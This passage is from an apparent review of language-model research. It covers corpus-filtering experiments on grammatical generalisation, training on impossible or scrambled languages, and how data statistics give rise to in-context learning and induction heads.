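The last candidate explanation was a cruder one, based on word frequency. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which alone would favour "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Misra and Mahowald deleted text until the two were equally common, and scores again fell sharply. This result is weaker evidence that the models had learned anything abstract, since a model that only counts four-word sequences showed a similar drop. Because this test required by far the largest deletion, they also deleted an equal amount of unrelated text as a control, which lowered scores less than the key targeted removals did.

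The experiments measured the effect of each removal by the average SLOR of the real phrase, not by the model's accuracy against the four corruptions. The phrase became less likely, but these results don't establish whether the model stopped preferring it to "a five beautiful days".

Removing the related phrases had a smaller effect once the 2,448 instances were back in the corpus, though for some of them it was still significant. Misra and Mahowald also split the instances into two halves of 1,224, one that often repeated the same adjectives, numbers and nouns and one that varied them. Models trained with the varied half gave higher scores to unseen examples. Since the halves were the same size, the difference comes from variety. Varying only the numbers made no difference, perhaps because numbers are so interchangeable that a few are enough.

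### Fifteen filters and two architectures

A result from one rare construction might not hold for others. Patil and colleagues built fifteen filters for different parts of English grammar and applied each to a corpus of 83 million tokens from Wikipedia. They analysed every sentence with a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations between words, and preferred filters that deleted too much over ones that deleted too little. The filter for subjects like "a sketch of lights" or "the keys to the cabinet" removed 18.5 per cent of all sentences, while the narrowest filters removed about 0.01 per cent. Patil and colleagues then cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences.

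Twelve of the filters remove a grammatical configuration, and three remove it only for certain words. The passive filter, for instance, deletes passives of the verbs that appear in the BLiMP test and keeps all other passives, so the model has to extend the passive to verbs that appear in its training text only in other constructions.

They trained both transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) on each corpus. An LSTM is an older design that processes one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Both architectures had about 67 or 68 million weights. They measured the accuracy delta, which is a filtered model's BLiMP accuracy minus the average for the reference models.

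On the tests that matched each filter, the delta averaged −5.41 points for LSTMs and −4.62 for transformers, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages hide much of the variation between tests, so the table gives accuracy before and after filtering for six of them.

| Test pair (grammatical word first) | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 81.3% → 58.1% | 82.1% → 74.2% |
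| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 98.4% → 91.5% | 92.4% → 63.1% |
| There aren't many / all lights darkening | 96.5% → 80.1% | 95.3% → 83.2% |
| Most cashiers are disliked / flirted | 72.0% → 61.5% | 71.2% → 60.2% |
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 100% → 99.9% | 100% → 99.2% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 30.7% → 35.7% | 39.2% → 41.7% |

On pairs like "a sketch of lights", the LSTMs' accuracy fell most of the way to chance. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have scored close to zero, because that noun always has the wrong number in these pairs, so the LSTMs had not simply switched to that rule. The transformers lost far less accuracy here but did much worse on "only". Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", need a suitable word or construction earlier in the sentence to permit them. The filter had removed every sentence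 in which one followed "only". Other sentences give few hints that "only" permits "ever" while "even" does not, because this is largely a fact about those two words.

The same filter did not lower the transformers' accuracy on a related test, in which they had to prefer "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever" to "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever". Accuracy was 89.7 per cent before filtering and 91.9 per cent after. Both contain "only", so the test depends on the word's position and doesn't require distinguishing it from "even". Whether a model appears to have generalised can therefore depend on which pair the researcher uses.

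In the last row of the table, both architectures chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one even after training on the full corpus, and removing the relevant sentences slightly raised their scores. A positive delta here can't count as successful generalisation because the models had no ability to preserve, but it still pulls the average delta towards zero.

Accuracy can also hide a real loss. Before filtering, both architectures gave "she" a higher log-probability than "herself" in the sentence about Tara, by an average of 8.3 units. Filtering reduced that margin to between 4.5 and 4.9. The models still got nearly every pair right, but only because the original margin was so large. Patil and colleagues found more widely that filtering usually reduced the margin and that accuracy fell mainly where the margin had been small. Measured by margins, direct evidence therefore contributes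 more than the small average deltas suggest.

The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, with a perplexity of 47.1 against 53.6. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) But they were no better at generalising to withheld constructions, and filtering changed their judgments of individual sentence pairs more than it changed those of the LSTMs. How well a model predicts text is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles constructions missing from its training data.

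### Verbs that resist the passive

Some rules have exceptions that learners have to discover without anyone pointing them out. Leong and Linzen set out to separate two kinds of evidence that learners might use for verbs like "last". The entrenchment hypothesis is that learners go by how rarely a verb appears in the passive, and the affectedness hypothesis is that they go by its meaning.

The passive drop is how much worse a sentence scores in the passive than in the active. Human ratings, on a 100-point scale, fell by an average of 61.9 points for verbs of duration such as "last" and "take", compared with 8.9 for ordinary action verbs such as "push". For the models, the drop is a difference in log-probability. The models' drops correlated with the human ones at about 0.9 across the verbs tested, but at only 0.42 on an older and noisier set of 475 verbs.

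To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen made ordinary verbs as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as the exceptional ones. "Drop" occurred 3,279 times in active transitive sentences and 1,146 times in the passive, while "last" occurred 723 times and 4 times. They deleted sentences with "drop" until 3,253 actives and 18 passives remained, which matched the ratio for "last". They did this for twelve pairs of verbs and trained five models on each corpus. In every pair, the gap between the altered verb's active and passive scores grew by 2 to 4 points, while the gap for other verbs stayed the same. The altered verb became as bad in the passive as the verb it was matched to in only one pair, and there the other verb's gap had unexpectedly shrunk. Relative frequency is therefore only one of the causes.

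To test the role of affectedness, Leong and Linzen put "last", "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences that had contained verbs like "drop", so that a pilot, for example, "lasted" a bomb into the water. If meaning matters, these new contexts should make the three verbs more acceptable in the passive. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of a verb's active transitive uses, the loss of acceptability from active to passive shrank by 2.53 points on average. The change was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Leong and Linzen point out that "last" usually has no object, so the replacement changed only 9.1 per cent of its occurrences.

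Leong and Linzen then tested both factors at once with their invented verb, which appeared only in the active voice, from 0 to 2,000 times. In some corpora its objects were strongly affected, as in sentences about robbing or murdering, and in others they were not, as in sentences about hearing or fearing. The more often the verb appeared, the worse its passive became, as entrenchment predicts. The affectedness hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for the verb with affected objects, but the drop was larger. Leong and Linzen count this as support for the hypothesis, but if it is evidence at all, it is evidence against it. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it did not reliably grow with the number of occurrences, though it should have if the models had learned it from those contexts. Each condition also had its own test sentences, which may fully explain the effect. The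 case for affectedness therefore rests on the replacement experiment, and the case for entrenchment is much stronger.

Frequency also matters for rules that have no exceptions. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues removed more and more occurrences of a verb from a corpus, retrained the model each time, and measured how well it made the verb agree with its subject. Their results support the view that models learn frequent words better. English agreement follows the same rule for rare and common verbs, so a network that had fully learned the rule and each verb's forms would do equally well on both.

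### Where indirect evidence was not enough

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reported much less favourable results in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*. They added sentences instead of removing them. Each added sentence contained an invented word, written as an arbitrary tag, so they knew exactly how often it appeared in the training text. They mixed these sentences into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small transformer from scratch.

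Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "X has devoted herself" to "X has devoted himself", where X is the invented word. The training text might contain the correct sentence, the same structure with other words ("X is painting herself"), or a different structure that gives the same information ("X judges her work"). The researchers varied the number of exposures from 0 to 100 and tested seven grammatical phenomena.

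When the training data included the identical sentence, accuracy generally rose with exposure. When the training sentences had the same structure but different words, the models learned four of the phenomena, more slowly, and failed on the other three, including this one about "herself". Oba and colleagues call this lexically indirect evidence, but the term gives the models too much credit, because a filter on particular words, like the one Patil and colleagues used, would have deleted "X is painting herself" as direct evidence. When the structure differed too, the models rarely learned anything.

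In one case, extra evidence made the model less accurate. The test was whether an invented verb needs an object, as in "some trees X-ed the car". The training sentences with a different structure were like "every lion hunts what no prey can X", where the object, "what", comes before the verb. Accuracy fell steadily as the model saw more of these sentences. Oba and colleagues suggest that the model learned only that nothing follows X, and so treated X as a verb that takes no object.

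The designs differ too much to say for certain why these models failed when those of Misra and Mahowald succeeded, but some of the differences look important. A model that had never seen "a beautiful five days" had learned all its words from thousands of other sentences and only had to accept a new combination. More than 60,000 related phrases also supported combining "a" with a plural amount. The invented word, however, occurred nowhere else, so the model had to learn its properties from at most a hundred sentences. The transformers' trouble with "only" fits this account, since there too the missing information concerned a particular word.

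The form of the word also matters, and Oba and colleagues isolated its effect. In the main experiment, their plural nouns had no plural ending. When they added the ordinary "-s", accuracy on pairs such as "this X" and "these X" was 80.5 per cent for words the model had never seen, compared with 47.0 per cent without it. After 25 exposures, the scores were 99.5 and 76.2 per cent. Much of what looks like generalisation from little evidence may therefore come from familiar pieces of words, which a filter on whole constructions would not remove.

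A third difference may be whether a simpler pattern also fits the training text. For the sentences about lions and prey, the simpler pattern gave the wrong answer, and more evidence strengthened it. Simple patterns helped with "a beautiful five days", since adjectives so often follow "a". Size may matter as well. The corpus was about a sixth as large as BabyLM, and Oba and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently. An experiment that held the corpus and model fixed and varied only the familiarity of the words, or only the amount of related text, would be more informative than another demonstration on a new construction.

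The result also depends on how strictly a researcher defines success. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) deals with sentences such as "I know what the guest ate", in which "what" (the filler) belongs in the empty place after "ate" (the gap). A model with human-like knowledge should assign a higher probability to a gap when a filler comes before it. Some parts of a sentence, called islands, don't allow a gap inside them to be linked to a filler outside, so the filler should make no difference there. The strict standard requires the filler's effect inside an island to be indistinguishable from zero. A more lenient standard requires only that the effect be smaller than in simple sentences. A model that has learned that fillers matter less in certain places, but not that the link is impossible, would meet only the lenient standard.

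### Inside the models

Nearly all of these results concern preferences between sentences. The main exception is a 2021 study by Jaap Jumelet, Milica Denić and colleagues of polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", which combined filtered corpora with an analysis of the trained LSTMs. Linguists have a general explanation for where these words can appear, based on which inferences a sentence allows. "Nobody ate fruit" implies "nobody ate apples", which is an inference from the general case to the specific one, but "somebody ate fruit" does not imply "somebody ate apples". Polarity items are acceptable in sentences of the first type. The property that separates the two types is called monotonicity, and it applies across many constructions that look different.

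Patil and colleagues, who build on this study, report that probes could recover the monotonicity of a sentence's environment from the networks' activations, and that the networks' judgments about monotonicity correlated strongly with their judgments about polarity items. If a network has learned one property that many environments share, it can handle an environment in which it has never seen "ever". This also suggests that "only" might be hard because "Only Bill ate fruit" doesn't strictly imply "only Bill ate apples", as Bill may have eaten nothing but pears. That can't be the full explanation, since the LSTMs handled "only" fairly well without any examples.

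Showing that the networks used monotonicity, and did not merely encode it, would require changing their representation of it and checking whether their preference for "ever" changed too.

None of these studies traced a circuit in a reference model and then looked for it in the model trained without the construction. Patil and colleagues leave probing of their own models to future work. Agreement would be a good place to start. A researcher could find the attention heads that carry the number of "sketch" past "lights" to the verb in the reference model, then switch off those heads and the corresponding kind in the filtered model. If agreement broke down in both, the filtered transformers' 74 per cent would probably come from the same mechanism, learned from other sentences. If it broke down only in the reference model, the filtered transformers would have reached similar answers through a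 different mechanism.

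## Training on scrambled and artificial languages

Misra and Mahowald scrambled "a beautiful five days" but left the rest of their corpus in ordinary English. Other researchers alter every sentence, for instance by reversing word order throughout the corpus. These experiments show which kinds of language a network's architecture and training procedure make easy to learn, but they can't identify the sentences that learning a particular construction depends on.

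Linguists became interested in the question because Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the New York Times in 2023 that language models learn "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any human language, as easily as real ones. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains the argument, this makes models irrelevant to linguistics, because if a system can learn anything, its success with English doesn't help explain why human languages have the rules they do.

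### English with the order changed

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim. They made several versions of BabyLM, each by applying a different rule to every sentence, and trained GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) from scratch on each version, using five seeds. The table shows one sentence altered by some of the rules. The shuffles move tokens rather than whole words, and GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf".

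| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering in every group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
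| Reversal | Last token first | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Counting | A marker four words after the verb replaces its ending | He clean his very messy bookshelf S. |

The marker S means the subject is singular, and P means it is plural. In the control for the counting language, the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The reversed corpus and its control also contain a marker at a random place in each sentence, but the table omits this marker.

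Clear differences in perplexity appeared after about 500 training steps. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which became easier as the groups shrank from ten tokens to three. Ordinary English was easiest throughout. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs.

Because perplexity averages over all tokens, Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the markers. The control models did best throughout training. The counting models learned where the marker belonged, though less well, and they were better at counting tokens than words.

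The researchers then intervened on the networks' activations to find the mechanism. They gave a model two openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied the output of one layer at one position from the plural run into the singular run, to see whether the model then gave P a higher probability than S. Repeating this for every layer and position showed where the model represented the subject's number. In both the control and counting models, copying worked at the subject's position up to about the third layer, and after that at the last token before the marker. The control models reached nearly 100 per cent success by about 1,500 steps, earlier than the others.

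Kallini and colleagues conclude that the models develop natural solutions to unnatural patterns. The evidence supports this well for agreement, since all the models moved information about the subject's number to the position where it was needed. But the intervention compared only the markers S and P, at a point where a marker was due, so it doesn't show how the models counted to four, the unnatural part of the task.

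### Lost information and distant information

A scrambled language may have a higher perplexity simply because it is less predictable. The error that a language model minimises, cross-entropy, has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the language itself, which no model can remove. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities, q, are from the true ones, p. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per token, in bits, so it depends on both.

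Random shuffling increases H(p). Nine different tokens have 362,880 possible orders, so a random choice among them can add up to 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per token, which would quadruple even a perfect model's perplexity. GPT-2's difficulty with randomly shuffled text is therefore poor evidence about what it favours. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that models had trouble with random shuffles but easily learned several other impossible languages. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) goes further and denies that randomly shuffled text is a language.

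This objection doesn't apply to the fixed shuffles or to reversal. Anyone who knows the rule can undo them exactly, so the altered sentences carry as much information as the originals, and a perfect learner would reach the same perplexity on both. Any lasting gap in perplexity must therefore come from the learner. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) supports this with a measure of how hard it is to predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. Both LSTMs and transformers learned a language less well when this measure was higher.

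McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, separated distance from unpredictability more cleanly. They built artificial languages in which the nearest k symbols give no help at all in predicting the next one:

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is the amount of information that W and Cₙ give about each other. For k = 2, the languages drew on three sources of symbols, A, B and C. The control language grouped each source's symbols in one block, as in AAABBBCCC, while the other language took one symbol from each source in turn, as in ABCABCABC. The two languages contained the same symbols and were equally unpredictable overall.

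GPT-2 came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error on every language, for k from 1 to 8. But it learned the interleaved languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with k. Distance therefore affected how fast the model learned but not its final performance. A gap after a fixed number of steps, like the one Kallini and colleagues found, could partly reflect unfinished learning. However, these languages had only six symbols, and interleaving also made the dependencies cross one another, so the result may not carry over to English.

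Transformers can attend to distant tokens as directly as to near ones, which makes a preference for locality surprising. McInnerney and colleagues suspect the preference comes from predicting text from left to right. DeBERTa, a masked model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as their controls. But DeBERTa differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so this result only weakly supports their explanation.

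### Tests in other languages

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in twelve languages. Their texts were translations of the same sentences, so content could not explain differences between languages. Models had lower average perplexity on each original language than on any of its shuffled or reversed versions, except that Italian was no easier than Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped. Original and altered languages were less clearly separated when compared across languages. For example, English shuffled in groups of three was easier than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

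Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, and found that the originals were not reliably easier to learn. The original was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). It was easier than the locally shuffled version in eight of the nine languages, but easier than the fully reversed version in only two. Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between versions of one language.

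Comparisons within a language are more informative, because scrambled English and ordinary Russian differ in far more than the scrambling. The two studies still disagree, however. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, whereas the other two teams' shuffles could break words apart, as in the bookshelf example. Breaking words apart may have made the altered languages harder to learn for reasons unrelated to grammar. Ziv and colleagues also used different text and training settings, and apparently did only one run per corpus, judging by their reported computing time. Counting wins gives a negligible difference the same weight as a large one, and many of their learning curves almost coincided.

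Results for reversed text vary widely, although reversal should be the clearest case because it destroys no information. Kallini and colleagues found that it made little difference, and Ziv and colleagues usually found no difference. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, GPT-2's final error was 1.81 on reversed English and 0.83 on ordinary English. Ziv and colleagues argue that if learning curves reveal something important about the learner, reasonable changes to the training settings shouldn't overturn the result. This is a fair objection to attributing any one of these gaps to the architecture.

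Yang and colleagues found another problem with perplexity when they reordered only the words within noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. They put each language into five fixed orders, including two that linguists have not found in any language, as in "books three the fantastically interesting". Average perplexity was lower for all five than for the unaltered text, though the difference was significant only in English. Even imposing English's own usual order lowered it, probably because this removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". A more regular language is easier to predict, whether or not a human could learn it. In a second test, models trained on the two unattested orders were less consistent in favouring the order they had learned than models trained on ordinary text.

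### Counting words or following phrases

The counting language comes closest to a rule that linguists consider impossible. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that its control is the wrong one because the counting rule puts the marker at a distance from the verb, while the control puts it next to the verb. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance. Human languages have many long-distance rules, but these depend on phrases, not word counts.

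Hunter proposes a language in which the marker comes after the verb's object, however long the object is. This phrase rule gives "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", while placing the marker four words after the verb gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". If GPT-2 shared the human preference for rules based on phrases, it should learn the phrase rule more easily than the counting rule. Hunter is right that the original experiment can't show this, and a preference for nearby information would alone explain its result.

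Kallini and colleagues, however, were targeting only the claim by Chomsky and his co-authors that models can't distinguish possible from impossible languages at all. GPT-2's trouble with the fixed shuffles counts against that claim, but it doesn't show that GPT-2's boundary between the two matches that of humans. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticises the ranking of languages by impossibility as arbitrary and notes the lack of human comparisons. In defence of the method, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) proposes refining architectures until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then asking what the successful ones have in common with human learners.

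*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that word counting raised perplexity by 32.9 per cent for GPT-2 but by only 1.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The larger models had already learned ordinary language and received only further training on the altered text, so this is not a controlled-rearing result and does not settle the matter in Chomsky's favour. They could have learned to convert the altered text back to English. For the random shuffle, where no such conversion is possible, the perplexity gap rose from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent as the Qwen models got larger.

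### Shuffled text first, ordinary English later

Researchers can also train a network on altered text first and then on ordinary language, to see whether what it learned from the altered text is still useful. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa, another masked model, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia in which they had moved every word to a new place in its sentence. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary English for tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

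The shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one trained on normal text. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 18 points lower. Most of the benefit of pretraining on these tasks therefore came from learning which words occur together. Even on a paraphrase test designed to depend on word order, the shuffled model scored 89.7 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for the model trained on normal text.

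The model could have learned some word order during fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that it could do without it. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. Some tasks were also fairly easy. A network with no pretraining scored 81.5 per cent on the question pairs, not far below the normal model's 91.3.

Agreement tests without any fine-tuning gave very different results. On Wikipedia sentences with another noun between subject and verb, the normal model chose the right verb form 91.2 per cent of the time and the shuffled model 59.0 per cent, where chance is 50. Much less of this loss showed up in probing. A probe that recovered grammatical relations from the activations scored 80.4 per cent on the normal model, 69.3 on the shuffled model and 74.2 on the model trained on random words. Since random words have no syntax to learn,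 the probe must have learned much of the task from its own labelled examples.

The shuffled text also kept some of the original order, because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2022 that this partly explains why models trained on shuffled text retain information about the original word order.

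### Music, code and matching pairs

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) first trained LSTMs on data that contained no human language (piano music, Java code or artificial sequences). They then froze all the weights except those that represent individual words, and trained the unfrozen weights on Spanish. The network could therefore learn new vocabulary but had to combine the words using what it had learned before. The table gives average perplexity on Spanish over five seeds.

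| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 256.2 |
| Nested pairs | 171.0 |
| Crossing pairs | 170.3 |
| Java code | 139.1 |
| Japanese | 108.5 |
| English | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 52.3 |

Training on music cut perplexity on Spanish almost in half compared with training on random words, although music shares no vocabulary with Spanish and the music corpus was less than a quarter as long. Something about how the notes relate to one another must have been useful. To find out what it was, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky built two artificial corpora in which every symbol appears twice. The pairs nest like brackets in one corpus, as in "5 8 8 5", and can cross in the other, as in "5 8 5 8". The two corpora helped equally, even though many linguists regard nesting as central to human language.

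Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that learning to look back for a related item may be as useful to an LSTM as learning to handle nesting. However, their two corpora also differed in the distances between paired items. They based the distances for crossing pairs on those between related words in Spanish, while the bracket rule determined the distances for nested pairs. Realistic distances may have made up for the lack of nesting. Even Japanese, which is grammatically distant from Spanish, helped more than either corpus, so pairing accounts for only part of what languages share.

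*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also finds that training on music helps with language, and attributes the benefit to attention weights carried over from that training. This would fit the results for paired symbols, since a transformer uses its attention heads to draw on earlier tokens.

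## Changing sequence statistics to produce in-context learning and induction heads

In both ordinary text and the paired symbols that helped an LSTM learn Spanish, something that appears once is likely to appear again soon. For example, a surname that is rare in English overall may occur ten times in one news story. This tendency to cluster is called burstiness, and experimenters can vary it to see how it affects what a network learns.

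Burstiness matters because a network can find an answer in two ways. In-weights learning stores information in the weights during training, as when a language model completes "the capital of France is". In-context learning uses information in the current input. Given "cat: miaow, florp: zing, dog: woof, florp:", a model can answer "zing" even if it never saw "florp" in training. Researchers had earlier produced this ability deliberately by changing which label went with each item in every training sequence, so that memorising the pairs did not help. Language models, however, acquire it from ordinary text.

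### How an induction head copies

The simplest in-context learning is the copying that an induction head performs. This copying requires two attention heads in different layers. For example, after the text "Mara Quill opened the door. Mara", the next word should be "Quill".

The early head always attends to the previous token. At "Quill", it copies information about "Mara" into the activations, which then record both the word and what came before it. At the second "Mara", the later head attends to the position where "Mara" is recorded as the previous word, which is "Quill", and copies "Quill" to the output. The later head is the induction head, though some researchers use the name for the pair. It needs the early head because the activations for "Quill" and the second "Mara" have nothing in common before the early head acts.

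Researchers detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They feed the model n random tokens, usually 50, and then the same n tokens again. The score for a head h is

PS(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ aₕ(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here aₕ(i, j) is the share of head h's attention from position i that goes to position j. For example, token 60 repeats token 10, so the score counts the attention from token 60 to token 11. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use the statistics of English to predict them. The score measures only where a head attends, so researchers also check how much the head raises the correct token's output score and whether the whole model predicts that token.

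### Handwritten characters and their labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the statistics of the training data that make a transformer learn in context. They used images instead of text so that they could control every statistic. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people.

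Each training sequence contained eight images of characters, each followed by its label, and a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight. So did a different character, so the network couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the researchers drew all the images at random. With 1,600 characters, the first eight images included the ninth image's character only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the network had to rely on its weights.

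A network gives the same answer on a bursty sequence whether it has memorised the labels or looks them up in the context. Chan and colleagues therefore needed separate tests to tell which strategy a trained network used.

To test in-context learning, they showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen in training. They randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1 for each sequence, then had the network label a ninth image, which was a new example of one of the two. They compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing would succeed half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth image's character never appeared in the first eight images. Guessing would then succeed about once in 1,600 attempts.

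The network was a 12-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps, with three or five seeds per condition. Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning.

They then fixed the bursty share at 90 per cent and increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. This again strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each character now appeared a sixteenth as often, but this doesn't fully explain the slower memorising, because the networks were slower even after the same number of exposures to each character. They also made 12,800 classes by rotating and mirroring the images, and the trend continued. This last test is less reliable because some characters look the same after rotation and so in effect had several labels.

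Giving a character several labels also promoted in-context learning. The label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning through a document.

In-context learning tended to increase with within-class variation, which surprised the researchers. In the easiest condition, a character was always the same image. In harder ones, they added random noise to that image or used all 20 people's drawings. More variation makes a character harder to recognise by either in-context learning or memorising, but it harmed memorising more. The effect had a limit, because the full set of drawings was difficult for both strategies.

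Burstiness makes the context more useful, while the other changes make memorising harder or less reliable. The experiments therefore suggest that a transformer learns to use its context when memorising in its weights works poorly by comparison. Chan and colleagues also found that in-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes.

### A skewed distribution

Language models both remember facts and learn in context, but the networks so far did mainly one or the other. In those experiments every character was equally common. Words are not, and their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the item with rank x is

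p(x) = x^(−α) / Σₖ k^(−α)

The most common item has rank 1, the sum runs over all the items, and α sets how skewed the distribution is. With 12,800 classes and α = 0, each class accounts for about 0.008 per cent of the data. With α = 1, the most common class accounts for about 10 per cent and the top ten for 29 per cent. With α = 3, the top three account for 97 per cent.

At α = 0, the networks learned in context but not in their weights. Greater skew reduced in-context learning and helped the networks memorise the ten most common characters. At α = 1, they did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues suggest that memorising the common characters was useful to the networks, while the many rare ones kept the context useful too. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

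Two details make the combination less impressive. The networks never memorised the rare characters, whatever the exponent, so their in-weights knowledge covered only a handful of classes. The in-context test also restricted their answers to the two labels in the sequence. When they could give any label, the networks trained at α = 1 still scored above chance but often gave a label that wasn't in the context, so they had both abilities but didn't reliably use the right one.

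### Recurrent networks

The same data did not produce in-context learning in every architecture. Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network on 1,600 characters, with 90 per cent of sequences bursty. They ran each architecture with 2 and 12 layers and 15 combinations of training settings, for 90 runs in all. No recurrent network scored above chance on the in-context test. The transformers also matched or slightly outperformed the recurrent networks at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks did not fail because they had memorised instead.

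The researchers describe the networks as matched in size, but the 12-layer transformer had about 831,000 weights and the 12-layer LSTM about 628,000. This gap seems too small to explain the LSTM's complete failure. A more likely reason is that a recurrent network's memory has a fixed size, while attention can look up any earlier position. This limit makes in-context learning harder but not impossible, since Ivan Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that all the architectures they tested, including recurrent ones, could learn in context under some conditions.

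### Why the circuit appears suddenly

A network's in-context learning often stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, class number and skew in a minimal attention-only network on a simpler task, which made the rise easier to study. The rise coincided with the formation of an induction head. Reddy built a model of that head with two parameters, one for each attention step, and the model showed the same dependence on the data.

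Reddy traces the sudden rise to three quantities that the network learns in sequence, each nested inside the next. The early head's attention determines what the later head can match, and the later head's attention determines what reaches the output. As a simplification, suppose the network's use of its context is the product of three strengths, a × b × c. The benefit of increasing a slightly is then proportional to b × c, which is 0.0001 when all the strengths are 0.01 and 0.25, or 2,500 times as large, when they are all 0.5. Training therefore makes almost no progress at first, but each gain speeds up the next.

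Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar network mathematically. The network has 28D² weights, where D is the number of values representing each item, so it has 114,688 weights when D is 64. They prove that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of D. When they trained the network, only three of these changes grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third copies that label to the output. Together, these three are exactly an induction head. When they let only these three change, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

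They also prove that the three always grow in a fixed order, which follows from the design. The output strength has to grow first, because the heads can't affect the prediction while it is zero. It can grow first because even a head that attends evenly to everything passes on a mixture containing the right label. The later head's matching grows next, since the early head's work makes no difference until the later head uses it.

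The proof that there are only 19 directions assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the whole data distribution, and that no direction in the space of items is special. Networks trained in the usual way, on random batches, still ended with weights of the predicted form. This is good evidence that the account fits the task, but it doesn't show that language models start from similar conditions.

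### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks first relied on the context and later shifted towards their weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found this shift across a range of model sizes and datasets. In-context learning appeared, then gave way to in-weights learning while the training error kept falling, so a researcher could not have detected the change from the error alone. Penalising large weights during training seemed to make in-context learning last longer.

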